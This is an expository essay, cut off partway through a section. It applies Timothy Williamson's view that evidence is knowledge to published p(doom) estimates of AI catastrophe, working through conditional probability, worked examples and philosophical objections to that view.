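# Probability relative to knowledge, and what it makes of estimates of AI catastrophe

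## Probability, evidence and p(doom): the basic terms

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI researchers, company heads and forecasters have given figures from a fraction of 1% to 99.99% in interviews, surveys and posts, and each speaker decides what counts as doom and by when it would have to happen. There are no past cases to check these figures against, so a reader needs some other account of what makes one figure better than another. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson offers one, though he did not develop it with AI in mind. He holds that a person's evidence is everything the person knows, and that the probability of a hypothesis for that person is its probability given that knowledge.

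### What the reported figures are about

The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, with a post accusing the leading AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

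The 10% figure also appears in other surveys, but for different events. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% from the latest round of AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, which began in 2016. The survey asked, with no deadline, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gives this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. A study by two MIT groups,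 summarised in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, sets the lowest threshold for a catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause one by 2030.

These answers disagree more than the shared figure suggests. If one event cannot happen without another, it cannot be more probable than the other. AI killing all humans by 2036 would be one instance of what AI Impacts asked about, so anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate has to answer the AI Impacts question with more than 10%, and probably a good deal more, since that question also covers disempowerment and all later dates. The gap between Hubinger and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is wider. Its median expert put the probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at 5%, even assuming rapid progress. That is less than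 half of Hubinger's figure, for an event that is far easier to bring about and has some fourteen more years to happen.

Other reports lack the details needed for such a comparison. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without specifying an event or a date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records an estimate of about 50% for human extinction, with no time period, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown intervenes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%. It also notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others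 mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

### Chance, credence and evidential probability

Two people can agree on the event and the period and still mean different things by "the probability is 10%". A coin toss shows the difference. Ana tosses a fair coin and covers it before anyone has looked. Ben is standing next to her. What is the probability that the coin shows heads?

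Chance is the physical probability of an event, independent of what anyone believes or knows. While the coin was in the air, the chance of heads was one half. Now that it has landed, the chance is 1 if it shows heads and 0 if it shows tails, and neither Ana nor Ben can say which.

Credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Ben has a hunch that a coin will land heads and is 90% sure of it, his credence in heads is 0.9. The hunch may be silly, but "I'm 90% sure" is still a true report of his state of mind.

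Evidential probability is the probability of a hypothesis given everything a person knows. Suppose Ana tosses a coin and covers it with her hand. Ben knows that she tossed it and that it is fair, but nothing else that bears on how it landed. For him, the evidential probability of heads is 1/2, whatever his hunch and however the coin landed. If Ana looks and sees heads, it becomes 1 for her and stays at 1/2 for him.

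Few people who state a p(doom) seem to mean a chance. If facts already in place settle whether AI will destroy humanity, as the covered coin's position settles whether it shows heads, then the chance of doom is 0 or 1 today and every figure in between is wrong. Most p(doom) figures read more naturally as credences, or degrees of confidence. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gives a probability of more than 50% that humanity does not have another decade. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* adds that he has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years, which is the kind of conduct we should expect from someone with that credence. A survey median also describes credences, since it is the middle value of the respondents' degrees of confidence. The credence reading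 is harder to apply to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which asks 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, because it is disputed whether a language model has credences for its answers to express.

Yet speakers often want to claim more than that they feel a certain way. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling", which describes credence. But on the BBC in September 2026 he called 10% for the death of all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", while adding that nobody knows how to estimate it, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. Calling a number reasonable implies a standard beyond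 one's own gut feeling. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a sensible estimate would look like. In ordinary forecasting, one defines the event precisely, sets a deadline and judges the estimate by the outcome, but nobody would be alive to check a forecast of human extinction. Evidential probability offers a standard that can be applied now, by comparing the number with how strongly the speaker's knowledge supports the prediction.

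### Conditional probability

To say what "given everything a person knows" means takes one piece of mathematics. The conditional probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability that e is true:

P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e)

The conditional probability P(h | e) is P(h and e) divided by P(e), so it is defined only where P(e) is greater than 0. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Ana picks a coin without looking and tosses it, and it lands heads. Let h be the hypothesis that she picked the two-headed coin, and e the fact that the toss landed heads. Before the toss, P(h) is 1/2. The two-headed coin always lands heads, so P(h and e) is also 1/2. The probability that she picked the fair coin and it landed heads is 1/4, so P(e) is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Hence P(h | e) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. In 400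 repetitions, we would expect about 300 heads, about 200 of them from the two-headed coin.

The prior is the distribution one starts from, here 1/2 for each coin. Conditionalising means replacing the probability of h with the probability of h given e, so 1/2 becomes 2/3. If a second toss of the same coin also lands heads, the probability rises to 4/5. Updating from 2/3 on the second toss alone gives the same result as updating from 1/2 on both tosses at once.

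The prior in this example already depends on Ana's knowledge that the drawer holds two coins of these kinds and that she chose one without looking. One can ask what the probabilities were before she knew that, and keep asking until no knowledge is left to remove.

### Williamson's formula

Williamson's view starts there. For a person S and a hypothesis h,

P_S(h) = P(h | K_S)

where K_S is the conjunction of all that S knows, and P is what this text calls the intrinsic prior: a distribution that measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation, and that is no one's credence. To find the evidential probability of h for S, one takes P and conditionalises it on the whole of S's knowledge in a single step. The thesis that a person's total evidence is exactly the totality of what the person knows goes by the label E=K, and it needs an argument of its own, since many philosophers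 would count less as evidence, or different things.

The subscript on K means that doom has an evidential probability only for a particular person at a particular time. P has no subscript, so two people who know exactly the same things have the same evidential probability for every hypothesis, however far apart their credences are. Since nobody can know a falsehood, K_S contains no false beliefs. If someone believes a fabricated story about an AI system, the story's content is not in K_S, although the fact that she read it may well be.

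The formula also clarifies the conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute's experts suppose rapid progress, they add a proposition r, which they do not know, to what they know, so their estimate has the form P(h | K_S and r). Calculating P(h | K_S) also requires a probability for r. For example, a forecaster might accept both of the panel's median figures for 2100, 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and treat rapid and slow progress as the only two possibilities. Her overall figure is then 6% if she gives rapid progress a probability of 50%, and 3.6% if she gives it 20%. Her p(doom) equals the headline 10% only if she is certain of rapid progress.

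Williamson set out the view in a 1998 paper, "Conditionalizing on Knowledge", and then in his book *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). His approach to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, is called "knowledge-first" because he doesn't try to define knowledge as belief plus something else, and instead uses it to explain other things, including evidence. *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson 2022) traces one root of this approach to his early work on things that people cannot tell apart. Nobody can tell two rods of exactly the same length apart by length, but a person might rationally and wrongly believe that they differ. If telling things apart were a matter of rational belief, that person would count as having told the rods apart. So the information that settles what someone can discriminate must contain only truths, a condition that knowledge meets and rational belief does not. Williamson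 has continued to defend the thesis that evidence is knowledge. His list of works, *Publications in reverse chronological order* (2024), includes a chapter called "E = K, but what about R?".

### What the formula asks of a p(doom)

Applied to any reported figure, the formula raises three questions: what is in K, what P is, and whether the speaker can tell.

What is in K depends on who is speaking and when. Hubinger works at Anthropic and may know results that outsiders don't. If he does, his evidential probability of extinction can differ from theirs without anyone being mistaken. The AI Impacts respondents answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Even if their median was a fair response to what they knew then, it tells us little about the probability given what they know now. Some of what speakers say about AI may also not be knowledge. A confident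 expectation that the next generation of models will escape human control is not part of K unless the speaker knows that they will.

An example from *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, illustrates the difficulty over P. A six-sided die has a star on one side and nothing on two others, and nobody has seen the remaining three. How probable is a star on the next roll? The visible star contributes 1/6, and the three unseen sides contribute 3/6 multiplied by q, the probability that an unseen side bears a star. If q is 1/3, the proportion among the sides already seen, the answer is 1/3. If q is 1/2, the answer is 5/12. If q is 0 or 1, the answer is 1/6 or 4/6. Lohn would have analysts report these last two numbers, the first as the strength of the evidence for a star and the second as what the evidence leaves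 possible. What anyone knows about the die does not by itself determine q, so q has to come from the intrinsic prior. If the prior gives q no definite value, the formula gives no definite answer.

Lohn argues from cases like this that experts should stop using a single probability when they discuss AI catastrophe, where ignorance matters much more than randomness. The worry bears on Williamson's view, because P_S(h) can be 0.25 when plentiful evidence divides one to three, and also when scant evidence divides one to three and nearly everything else is unknown. A defender of the view can reply that the difference lies in K, which we can describe separately. That is fair, but it means a policymaker needs that description as well as the number.

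If the formula gives a speaker S an evidential probability P_S(h), it does so whether or not S can work out what it is. John Cook Wilson, who held the Wykeham chair a century before Williamson, thought that a thinker can in principle always distinguish knowing from not knowing. Williamson calls this quite implausible. If he is right, a researcher can mistake a firm belief about future AI systems for knowledge, reason from it correctly, and arrive at a figure that her evidence does not support, without being able to tell. Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk would then be compatible with there being a right figure for each person, and would count only against those who claim to have found theirs.

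## The claim that a person's evidence is everything the person knows

The formula P_S(h) = P(h | K_S) is only as good as the choice of K_S. Someone who conditionalises on too little gets a probability that ignores relevant facts, and someone who conditionalises on too much gets one that leans on things she has no right to rely on. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that the degree to which a hypothesis is confirmed must rest on the total evidence available, so we need to know what a person's evidence includes before we can calculate anything. E=K is Williamson's answer. Williamson (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, the paperback of his 2000 book, derives it from three premises:

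- All evidence is propositional.
- All propositional evidence is knowledge.
- All knowledge is evidence.

A proposition is something true or false that a "that" clause can express, such as "that the house was empty". By "knowledge" Williamson means knowledge of propositions, so E=K implies each of the three premises. The premises together also imply E=K, so a critic of E=K has to say which one fails.

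### What evidence does

Williamson bases his argument for this claim on how we use evidence in inquiry. *E = K, but what about R?*, a later handbook chapter, lists three uses. Evidence rules out hypotheses inconsistent with it. In inference to the best explanation, we choose the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. In probabilistic reasoning, we condition the probability of a hypothesis on the evidence, which is the e in P(h | e).

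Evidence must be a proposition to contradict a claim or to be explained. The proposition that the knife's blade has blood on it contradicts the defence's claim that the blade was clean, but the knife itself cannot contradict anything. Explanations have the form "A because B", where A and B are full sentences, so nobody can complete "Albania because ...". Explaining Albania means explaining some fact about it, such as that it exists, and explaining the knife means explaining why it has blood on it or how the accused came to own it.

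A bag holds ten balls, each red or black. Someone draws a ball twenty times, putting it back each time, and sees red fifteen times and black five times. If seven of the balls are red, the probability of that exact sequence of colours is 0.7^15 × 0.3^5. If five are red, it is 0.5^20, which is about twelve times smaller. So if the two hypotheses were equally probable at the start, the hypothesis that seven are red is now about twelve times as probable as the hypothesis that five are. This calculation uses the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis, so the evidence must be something that has a probability. The evidence is therefore that the draws came out in a certain way, since that is what has a probability.

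Williamson argues that the claim also covers perception, even though no description captures everything a walker sees of a mountain's outline. She can look at the mountain and think "it is that shape". Her thought is true or false, since the mountain could have had another shape, and she can remember it and use it to conclude that this is not Ben Nevis. He adds that she must be able to think the proposition, since she cannot reason from one she does not grasp.

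Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, considers E=K the best theory of evidence so far, but he denies that all evidence is propositional knowledge. He also finds Williamson's argument for the first premise unconvincing, though his own view is compatible with that premise. In *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, Kelly (2025) argues that a person's pain justifies her belief that she has a headache. Since evidence is what justifies belief, the pain is evidence, even though it is not a piece of propositional knowledge. If only propositions can have probabilities, Kelly says, we can calculate with the proposition that reports the pain and still count the pain itself as the evidence. He also denies that we only ever explain propositions, because we often explain particular events. Logins (2013), in *On Williamson's Account of Propositional Evidence*, finds that treating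 evidence as what a hypothesis explains has counterintuitive consequences.

This disagreement makes little difference when calculating a probability. Kelly and Williamson would both conditionalise on the proposition that she has a headache, and Williamson accepts that people use the word "evidence" more widely than he does. The disagreement matters only when someone has an experience without knowing any proposition that reports it, as may happen in Kelly's example of the knife below.

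### Why evidence has to be true

Suppose a detective has good reason to think that the suspect spent the night in Paris, when in fact he was in London. If "he was in Paris" were part of her evidence, the true hypothesis that he committed a murder in London that night would be inconsistent with her evidence, and she ought to rule it out. Any false proposition in her evidence would likewise rule out at least one truth, its own negation. Falsehoods can also contradict each other. If her evidence included both that the car was red all over and that it was blue all over, the evidence would have probability 0 and P(h | e) would be undefined. Known propositions are all true, and truths never contradict each other, so K_S is always consistent.

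Some philosophers nevertheless allow false evidence. Cloos argues that people can agree on what is relevant to an inquiry while having falsehoods among their evidence. Littlejohn and Dutant, in *Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false*, describe another such view in order to reject it. A person has an experience as of a red, bulgy tomato, and on this view her evidence may include the proposition that something red and bulgy is in front of her, even if nothing is. The view is appealing because it gives the same evidence to two people to whom everything seems the same. But if she is hallucinating and nothing is there, that true hypothesis has probability 0 on her evidence. She may reasonably think it very unlikely, but her evidence should not exclude it.

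Williamson holds that only truths can be evidence. In an example from *The Content of Legal Evidence* (Williamson 2025), a witness falsely testifies that Mr Brown spent the night with her. The court's evidence is that she testified to this, which is true. That still supports Mr Brown's alibi, but it leaves open that she lied. Similarly, if the water is at 20.1 degrees and a thermometer reads 20.0, "the water is at exactly 20.0 degrees" is false and cannot be evidence, while "the water is at about 20 degrees" is true and can be. Williamson warns that confusing the exact claim with the approximate one yields spurious counterexamples to the rule that evidence is true.

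True evidence can still support a false hypothesis. When someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, the police may know where her fingerprints were and what the witnesses said, and those truths make her guilt very probable. But true evidence can't make her guilt certain, because nothing false follows logically from truths.

### Why having evidence means knowing it

A truth that nobody has discovered is nobody's evidence, so a person must stand in some relation to a truth for it to be part of her evidence. In the handbook chapter, Williamson says only that knowledge is the obvious candidate for this relation. In the book, he argues for it with the example of a film of someone drawing balls from a bag and replacing them. The viewer has seen the first n draws, all red. She has not yet seen draw n+1, but she justifiably and correctly believes that it was red too. One false hypothesis is that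 draws 1 to n were red and draw n+1 was black. Another is that draw 1 was black and all the rest were red. Her evidence rules out the second hypothesis, because she saw that draw 1 was red, but it does not rule out the first. So her justified true belief about draw n+1 is not part of her evidence, and Williamson's explanation is that she does not know that draw n+1 was red.

If justified true belief were enough for evidence, a person could also gain evidence without observing anything more. After the viewer had seen a hundred red draws, her justified true belief that draw 101 was red would become part of her evidence and support the belief that draw 102 was red, which would then become evidence too. As long as the draws really were red, her evidence would come to include hundreds of draws she had never seen, and these would support conclusions about the bag that the first hundred do not.

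Williamson uses an example to argue against counting everything a person is in a position to know as her evidence, whether or not she actually knows it. Someone could come to know any one of several propositions by attending to it, but she cannot attend to all of them at once. A further claim is very probable given all of them together and very improbable given any fewer. If everything she is in a position to know were evidence, the claim would be very probable for her because of facts she could never attend to together.

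It would be worse to drop the knowledge requirement and count as evidence whatever a person correctly sees. Suppose she has taken a drug that gives her a 50% chance of hallucinating, and she sees snow falling. The snow is real, but because of the drug she cannot know that it is. If the snow were part of her evidence, she could rule out that she was hallucinating snow on a dry day, which she cannot do.

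A critic should attack this step. The film shows that a justified true belief can fail to be evidence. It doesn't show that all knowledge is evidence, or that only knowledge is. Williamson grants that the film can be explained equally well by the fact that the viewer has not observed draw n+1. So the film is consistent with a narrower view, on which evidence includes only observed facts, and with a broader one, on which it includes experiences as well as knowledge.

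### Whether all knowledge counts

Several philosophers have wanted to count only some of a person's knowledge as evidence. Carnap took evidence to be observational knowledge. *Evidence and Knowledge* (2011) defends the claims that only truths are evidence and that whatever a person knows without inference is evidence, while holding that E=K needs minor revisions. Williamson replies that any restriction must be justified by the role evidence plays. If someone knows a fact that bears on a hypothesis and leaves it out when assessing that hypothesis, she has not used her total evidence.

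Leaving out part of what a person knows can reverse the result, as an example from Williamson shows. A machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. One reliable report is that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. Of those 26 numbers, 25 are odd, so the probability that the number is odd is 25/26. Another reliable report is that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50, and on that report alone the probability is again 25/26. Anyone who knows both reports knows that the number is 50, so the probability that it is odd is 0.

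Ordinary practice also supports counting a wide class of facts as evidence. As Kelly points out, a prosecutor who cites the defendant's DNA on the murder weapon is citing a fact that nobody observed and that laboratory staff inferred from chemical and biological analysis. Climate scientists inferred that the oceans have warmed by comparing temperatures at different times, and they treat this as evidence of global warming. People can also share such evidence. If all the jurors know that the defendant's fingerprints were on the weapon, they have the same piece of evidence, whereas their private experiences could at best resemble each other. *Evidence and Inference* reaches E=K by considering how we use evidence. On its account, evidence is what allows us to make inferences that extend our knowledge.

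Williamson uses Holocaust denial to show why it matters that evidence can be public. If a person's evidence consisted of his own mental states, or of whatever he felt certain of, the beliefs of a sufficiently consistent and blinkered denier might fit his evidence very well. In fact, the evidence for the Holocaust consists of many kinds of historical facts, available to anyone who looks. Williamson thinks the denier's claim is not very probable even on the denier's own evidence. He also applies E=K to communities, whose knowledge can provide a wider body of evidence. On his account, a community's knowledge is neither everything that at least one member knows nor only what every member knows.

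Inference from statistics is a harder case, and the philosopher Jeffrey Dunn has objected that E=K lets people add to their evidence by inductive reasoning alone. The objection that has drawn the most replies, though, is that E=K lets a proposition support itself.

### A proposition as evidence for itself

For Williamson, e is evidence for h for a person S if and only if S's evidence includes e and P(h | e) > P(h). P may take some of S's knowledge into account, but it must leave out e, since otherwise P(e) would already be 1 and e could not raise the probability of anything. P(e | e) is 1, which is greater than P(e) whenever P(e) is less than 1, so if e is evidence for anything, it is evidence for itself.

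Jessica Brown's *Infallibilism and Evidential Support* (2018) describes someone who knows that Arctic sea ice is retreating. If we ask her for evidence that it is, she can mention satellite images, but "Arctic sea ice is retreating" would be a bizarre reply. Brown, who first raised this problem in *Infallibilism, evidence and pragmatics* (2013), thinks it is a serious one for anyone who counts all knowledge as evidence.

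Williamson agrees that it would be bizarre to cite a claim as evidence for itself, but denies that it would be false. Similarly, if asked who lives in the same house as Mary, nobody would answer "Mary", although she does live there. Someone who asks for evidence is usually challenging a claim, and repeating the claim does not meet the challenge. But sometimes a person has no other evidence to offer. If a doctor asks whether you feel a tingling sensation and you say no, you would be at a loss for further evidence, but the doctor will still rely on your answer. Williamson compares self-support to the convention in logic that every axiom has a one-line proof consisting of the axiom itself.

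Other philosophers have defended him. Diggin (2021), in *Everything Is Self-Evident*, argues that people often properly cite a truth as evidence for itself, only under another description. *How to be an infallibilist* (2022) argues that Brown's side faces the same objection, because if justified belief is enough to make something evidence, then known propositions are evidence too. Brown (2022) discusses a further defence by Fratantonio and Lasonen-Aarnio, who distinguish two readings of the claim that a known proposition is evidence for itself and find only one of them awkward.

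The defenders have the stronger case. The derivation above works for anything that counts as evidence on any theory, not just knowledge, provided that being evidence for a hypothesis means raising its probability. So if Brown's example is a problem for anything, it is a problem for that account of support. Self-support also doesn't give anyone an easy way to win an argument. Someone convinced that AI will destroy humanity gains nothing by citing that claim as evidence for itself. If she doesn't know it, it isn't evidence, and if she does know it, its probability on her evidence is already 1.

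A related oddity is that when one known proposition is evidence for another, the second is also evidence for the first. If someone knows that Henry V died in 1422 and that the history books give that date, each fact is evidence for the other. Williamson suggests calling e independent evidence for h only when the person's belief in e does not essentially depend on inferring it from h. If she learned the date from the books, their contents are independent evidence for the date, but the date is not independent evidence for their contents.

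### The illusory blood on the knife

Kelly objects that knowledge is too narrow a class to be all of a person's evidence, using an example that Williamson discusses at length. In the good case, a person sees blood on a knife and so knows it is there. In the bad case, there is no bloodied knife, but a demon gives her an experience she could not tell apart from the real one, and she believes there is blood on the knife. On E=K, her evidence includes the fact that there is blood on the knife in the good case but not in the bad one. Kelly can accept that difference, but he finds it much harder to accept that her belief in the bad case is no better than one she adopted on a whim. A defender of E=K therefore needs to say what evidence she has for that belief.

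In the book, Williamson answered that she knows that there appears to be blood on the knife, and that this truth supports the falsehood that there is blood on it. Kelly doubts that she knows this, because knowledge requires belief, and people who look at a knife normally form beliefs about the knife and not about how it appears to them. A young child might be able to think that there is blood on the knife without being able to think about appearances at all.

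In the handbook chapter, Williamson concedes for the sake of argument that the person in the bad case may have no evidence for her belief. He then distinguishes two senses of "reasonable". Evidential rationality is a matter of how strongly a person's evidence supports her belief, and dispositional rationality is a matter of how good the dispositions are that led her to it. A disposition here is a settled tendency to form beliefs in a certain way, and a good one typically produces knowledge, or at least beliefs that the evidence supports well. The deceived person uses the same eyesight and habits that give her knowledge every day, and they fail because a demon has interfered. Someone who believes things on a whim has a bad disposition, and this is the difference Kelly noticed between the two.

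The two kinds of rationality can also diverge in the other direction. A person with bad habits of belief may be lucky enough to gain knowledge by them, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio calls "unreasonable knowledge". Someone can also know a great deal and still be badly informed. Williamson describes a man who reads job applications closely when the candidates have the race and gender he prefers, and skims the rest. He may know everything he believes about the candidates, and his evidence may really favour a candidate of the preferred kind, but it is a biased sample. Williamson thinks the man was not open enough to acquiring evidence. A forecaster who reads only the papers that alarm her could go wrong in the same way without believing anything false.

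Kelly calls this answer "a step in the wrong direction" and prefers the one in the book. He compares the demon to a murderer who frames a butler by planting fingerprints and DNA. The murderer's plan works because the investigators respond rationally to their evidence. The demon does the same on a larger scale, so his victims should count as having evidence and believing rationally based on it.

The demon is less like the murderer than Kelly suggests. The murderer puts real fingerprints on a real weapon, which gives the investigators something true to know. The demon's victim, as Williamson has agreed to describe her, knows nothing that points to blood on the knife. Kelly's stronger example is a pair of victims of the same demon. Their beliefs about the world respond in exactly the same way to how things appear, but only one of them also forms beliefs about the appearances. On E=K only she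 has evidence, though her extra beliefs make no difference to how she arrives at her beliefs about the world. Kelly thinks a defender of E=K would do best to say that people can know how things appear to them without believing it, which means giving up the principle that knowledge requires belief.

Williamson's answer has drawbacks. A careful person who falls for a perfect illusion may have no evidence for what she believes, and whether she has any can depend on an idle habit. Evidential probability also no longer measures how well someone has reasoned. A person can have a p(doom) far from the evidential probability and still be reasonable in the dispositional sense, so the gap doesn't by itself show that she is irrational.

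Kelly proposes keeping all knowledge as evidence and adding experiences to it. The deceived person then has some evidence, and the person who sees real blood has more. To fit this into the formula, one would have to conditionalise on propositions that report a person's experiences even when she does not know them, so K_S would no longer be simply what S knows. This makes the formula less simple, but it would hardly change the probabilities for most questions about AI, because the relevant facts come from documents and data and seldom from a momentary experience.

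### A forged test report

A government analyst receives a report on the letterhead of an AI laboratory. According to the report, the laboratory's new model refused all 500 requests for help with a cyberattack. The analyst reads it carefully, finds nothing suspicious and believes it. In fact, a competitor forged the report, and nobody ran the tests.

On E=K, her evidence does not include that the model refused the requests, that the tests took place, or that the laboratory wrote the report, because all three are false, even though she believes them in good faith. Her evidence does include that she received a document on this letterhead, that it gives a figure of 500 refusals out of 500, and, if she has checked, that its format matches the laboratory's earlier reports. Kelly's worry about unnoticed appearances does not apply here, since an analyst who has read a report knows what is in it.

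These truths can strongly support the false claim. Suppose that, on the rest of her knowledge, the probability that the model has passed such a test is 1/2, and that a report like this would reach her with probability 0.9 if the model has passed and 0.1 if it has not. Given the report, the probability that the model passed is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If she takes the report's contents as fact, she will use 1 instead, which can make a large difference to later estimates. Say the probability that someone uses the model for a catastrophic attack is 0.1% if it passed and 5% if it did not. Taking the report's contents as fact, she arrives at 0.1%, but her evidence supports 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, almost six times as much.

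She has still been reasonable in the dispositional sense, since people who trust well-presented reports from established laboratories usually learn something true. Genuine results that a laboratory later corrects are harder to classify as evidence or not, but a forged result is clearly not evidence. When someone exposes the forgery, she learns that the report is fake and has to revise her figure, but she loses no evidence, because the 500 refusals were never part of it.

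## Evidence at probability one, lost evidence and the dogmatism paradox

The analyst with the forged report would have gone wrong by giving probability 1 to its contents, because she did not know them. If she had known them, probability 1 would have been correct. For any proposition e that a person S knows,

P_S(e) = P(e | K_S) = P(e and K_S) / P(K_S) = 1

K_S already contains e, so adding e changes nothing. On E=K, then, everything a person knows has evidential probability 1 for her, such as the capital of France or what she ate for breakfast. This is hard to accept, because people are not absolutely certain of most of what they know, and later evidence could make them doubt nearly all of it.

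### Probability 1 without certainty

If probabilities were credences, probability 1 would be complete certainty. Williamson describes a bet in which you win a penny if a proposition is true and die under torture if it is false. Almost everyone would refuse this bet on nearly any proposition. Ana knows that she had toast this morning, but she would still refuse to bet on it. She would also refuse to bet on a complicated theorem of logic, even though the axioms of probability give every logical truth probability 1.

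Ana's caution is compatible with a probability of 1, because evidential probability is not anyone's credence. A proposition can even have evidential probability 1 for someone who disbelieves it. Whatever follows logically from K_S has probability 1, whether or not S has drawn the conclusion. If someone knows every figure in a long column, the correct total has probability 1 for her before she adds them up, and it still does if she makes a mistake and becomes confident of a different total.

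Probability 1 also doesn't always mean that the evidence excludes every alternative. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The probability of at least one tail is 1, yet an endless run of heads is possible. If there are only finitely many possibilities and the intrinsic prior gives each of them more than 0, a proposition has probability 1 only when it follows from what the person knows.

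The penny bet is still a difficulty, because Ana should take it if she calculates its expected value from her evidential probabilities. Williamson answers that decision theory is no guide to evidential probability. A person's evidence includes facts about her own limitations, and a perfectly rational bettor might be unable to have that evidence. This protects the theory from the objection, but it also means that an evidential probability of 1 does not by itself justify acting as if nothing could go wrong. A government would need a further argument to get from the evidential probability of an AI catastrophe to a budget for preventing one.

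### How a proposition reaches 1

Jeffrey Dunn thinks that E=K contradicts itself here. Suppose someone wakes up and sees light through the curtains. The probability that the sun has risen was 0.5 before she saw the light, and conditionalising on the light raises it to 0.9. But people can come to know that the sun has risen by seeing such light, and if she does, E=K requires a probability of 1.

Williamson, in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, replies that the two probabilities hold at different times. When she has seen the light but not yet concluded that the sun has risen, the probability is 0.9. A few seconds later she draws that conclusion and thereby knows it, so her evidence has grown and the probability is 1. Dunn had considered this reply and objected that nothing from outside accounts for the rise from 0.9 to 1. Williamson answers that new evidence need not come from outside.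 For example, a person can meet someone who looks vaguely familiar and realise some minutes after leaving that it was John's sister. The realisation gives them new knowledge, although nothing new has reached their senses.

This makes E=K consistent, but it also means that evidential probability does not measure how well the evidence someone reasons from supports their conclusion. In another of Williamson's cases, someone sees white smoke rising from the Sistine Chapel and concludes that the cardinals have elected a pope. If they have, and the smoke is the official signal, she knows it and its probability is 1. If a disaffected Swiss Guard lit the fire while the cardinals were still voting, she doesn't know it, and its probability is still at most what the smoke gave it. The smoke looks the same in both cases, and she reasons from it in the same way. A reader who wants to measure how well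 the smoke supports the conclusion will prefer the lower probability it had before she drew it.

### Jeffrey's rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that experience often changes probabilities without making anything certain. His *Bayesianism with a Human Face* takes up an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener is about to hear a record of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and she gives each a probability of about 0.5. As soon as she hears the voice, her probability for Gielgud rises to about 0.9. She cannot say what about the voice convinced her, and would not recognise a correct description if somebody else wrote one. Jeffrey argues that she therefore has no sentence on which to conditionalise.

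His rule starts from the changed probabilities. If G is the hypothesis that Gielgud is reading and O that Olivier is, the new probability of any hypothesis h is

P_new(h) = P_new(G) × P_old(h | G) + P_new(O) × P_old(h | O)

Let h be the proposition, from Jeffrey's example, that the reader loved Vivien Leigh, whom Olivier married. Suppose h has probability 0.9 if the reader is Olivier and 0.1 if he is Gielgud. Before the record plays, P(h) is 0.5. Afterwards it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The rule applies only if hearing the voice doesn't change the probability of h given each reader. Ordinary conditionalising is the special case in which P_new(G) is 1.

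Williamson objects that the rule takes the 0.9 as given and does not address whether 0.9 was the right response to the voice. He adds that if we divide the possibilities finely enough, the rule can lead from almost any probabilities to almost any others. Jeffrey accepts that the finest division amounts to starting again, and says that a useful division has to be coarser. That is reasonable, but a coarse division still does not settle whether the listener should have moved to 0.9 or to 0.6. Jeffrey holds that sense experience causes beliefs but does not provide reasons for them. Williamson replies with the example of a superstitious man who sees a black cat and comes to believe that disaster is about to strike. The cat causes his belief too, but we still want to say that his evidence does not support it.

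Williamson suggests that the listener can conditionalise after all, on a proposition such as "it sounds like that". Whether she should move to 0.9 then depends on how probable it is that the voice is Gielgud's, given that sound and everything else she knows. This works if she knows such a proposition. But if she never forms a thought about how the voice sounds, as in Kelly's case of the knife, Jeffrey's rule lets the experience affect her probabilities and E=K does not. This advantage matters little for estimates of AI risk, because forecasters can usually say what they have read and seen.

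Jeffrey's rule can't account for later doubt either. If a proposition already has probability 1, it has probability 1 given G and given O, so the rule's weighted average of the two is also 1.

### Forgetting and the bag

Ordinary conditionalising also never lowers a probability of 1, so if people changed their probabilities only in this way, anything that had once been evidence would keep probability 1 forever. Jeffrey avoids this by denying that experience must give any proposition about the world probability 1. Williamson accepts that evidence has probability 1 but denies that this probability must be permanent.

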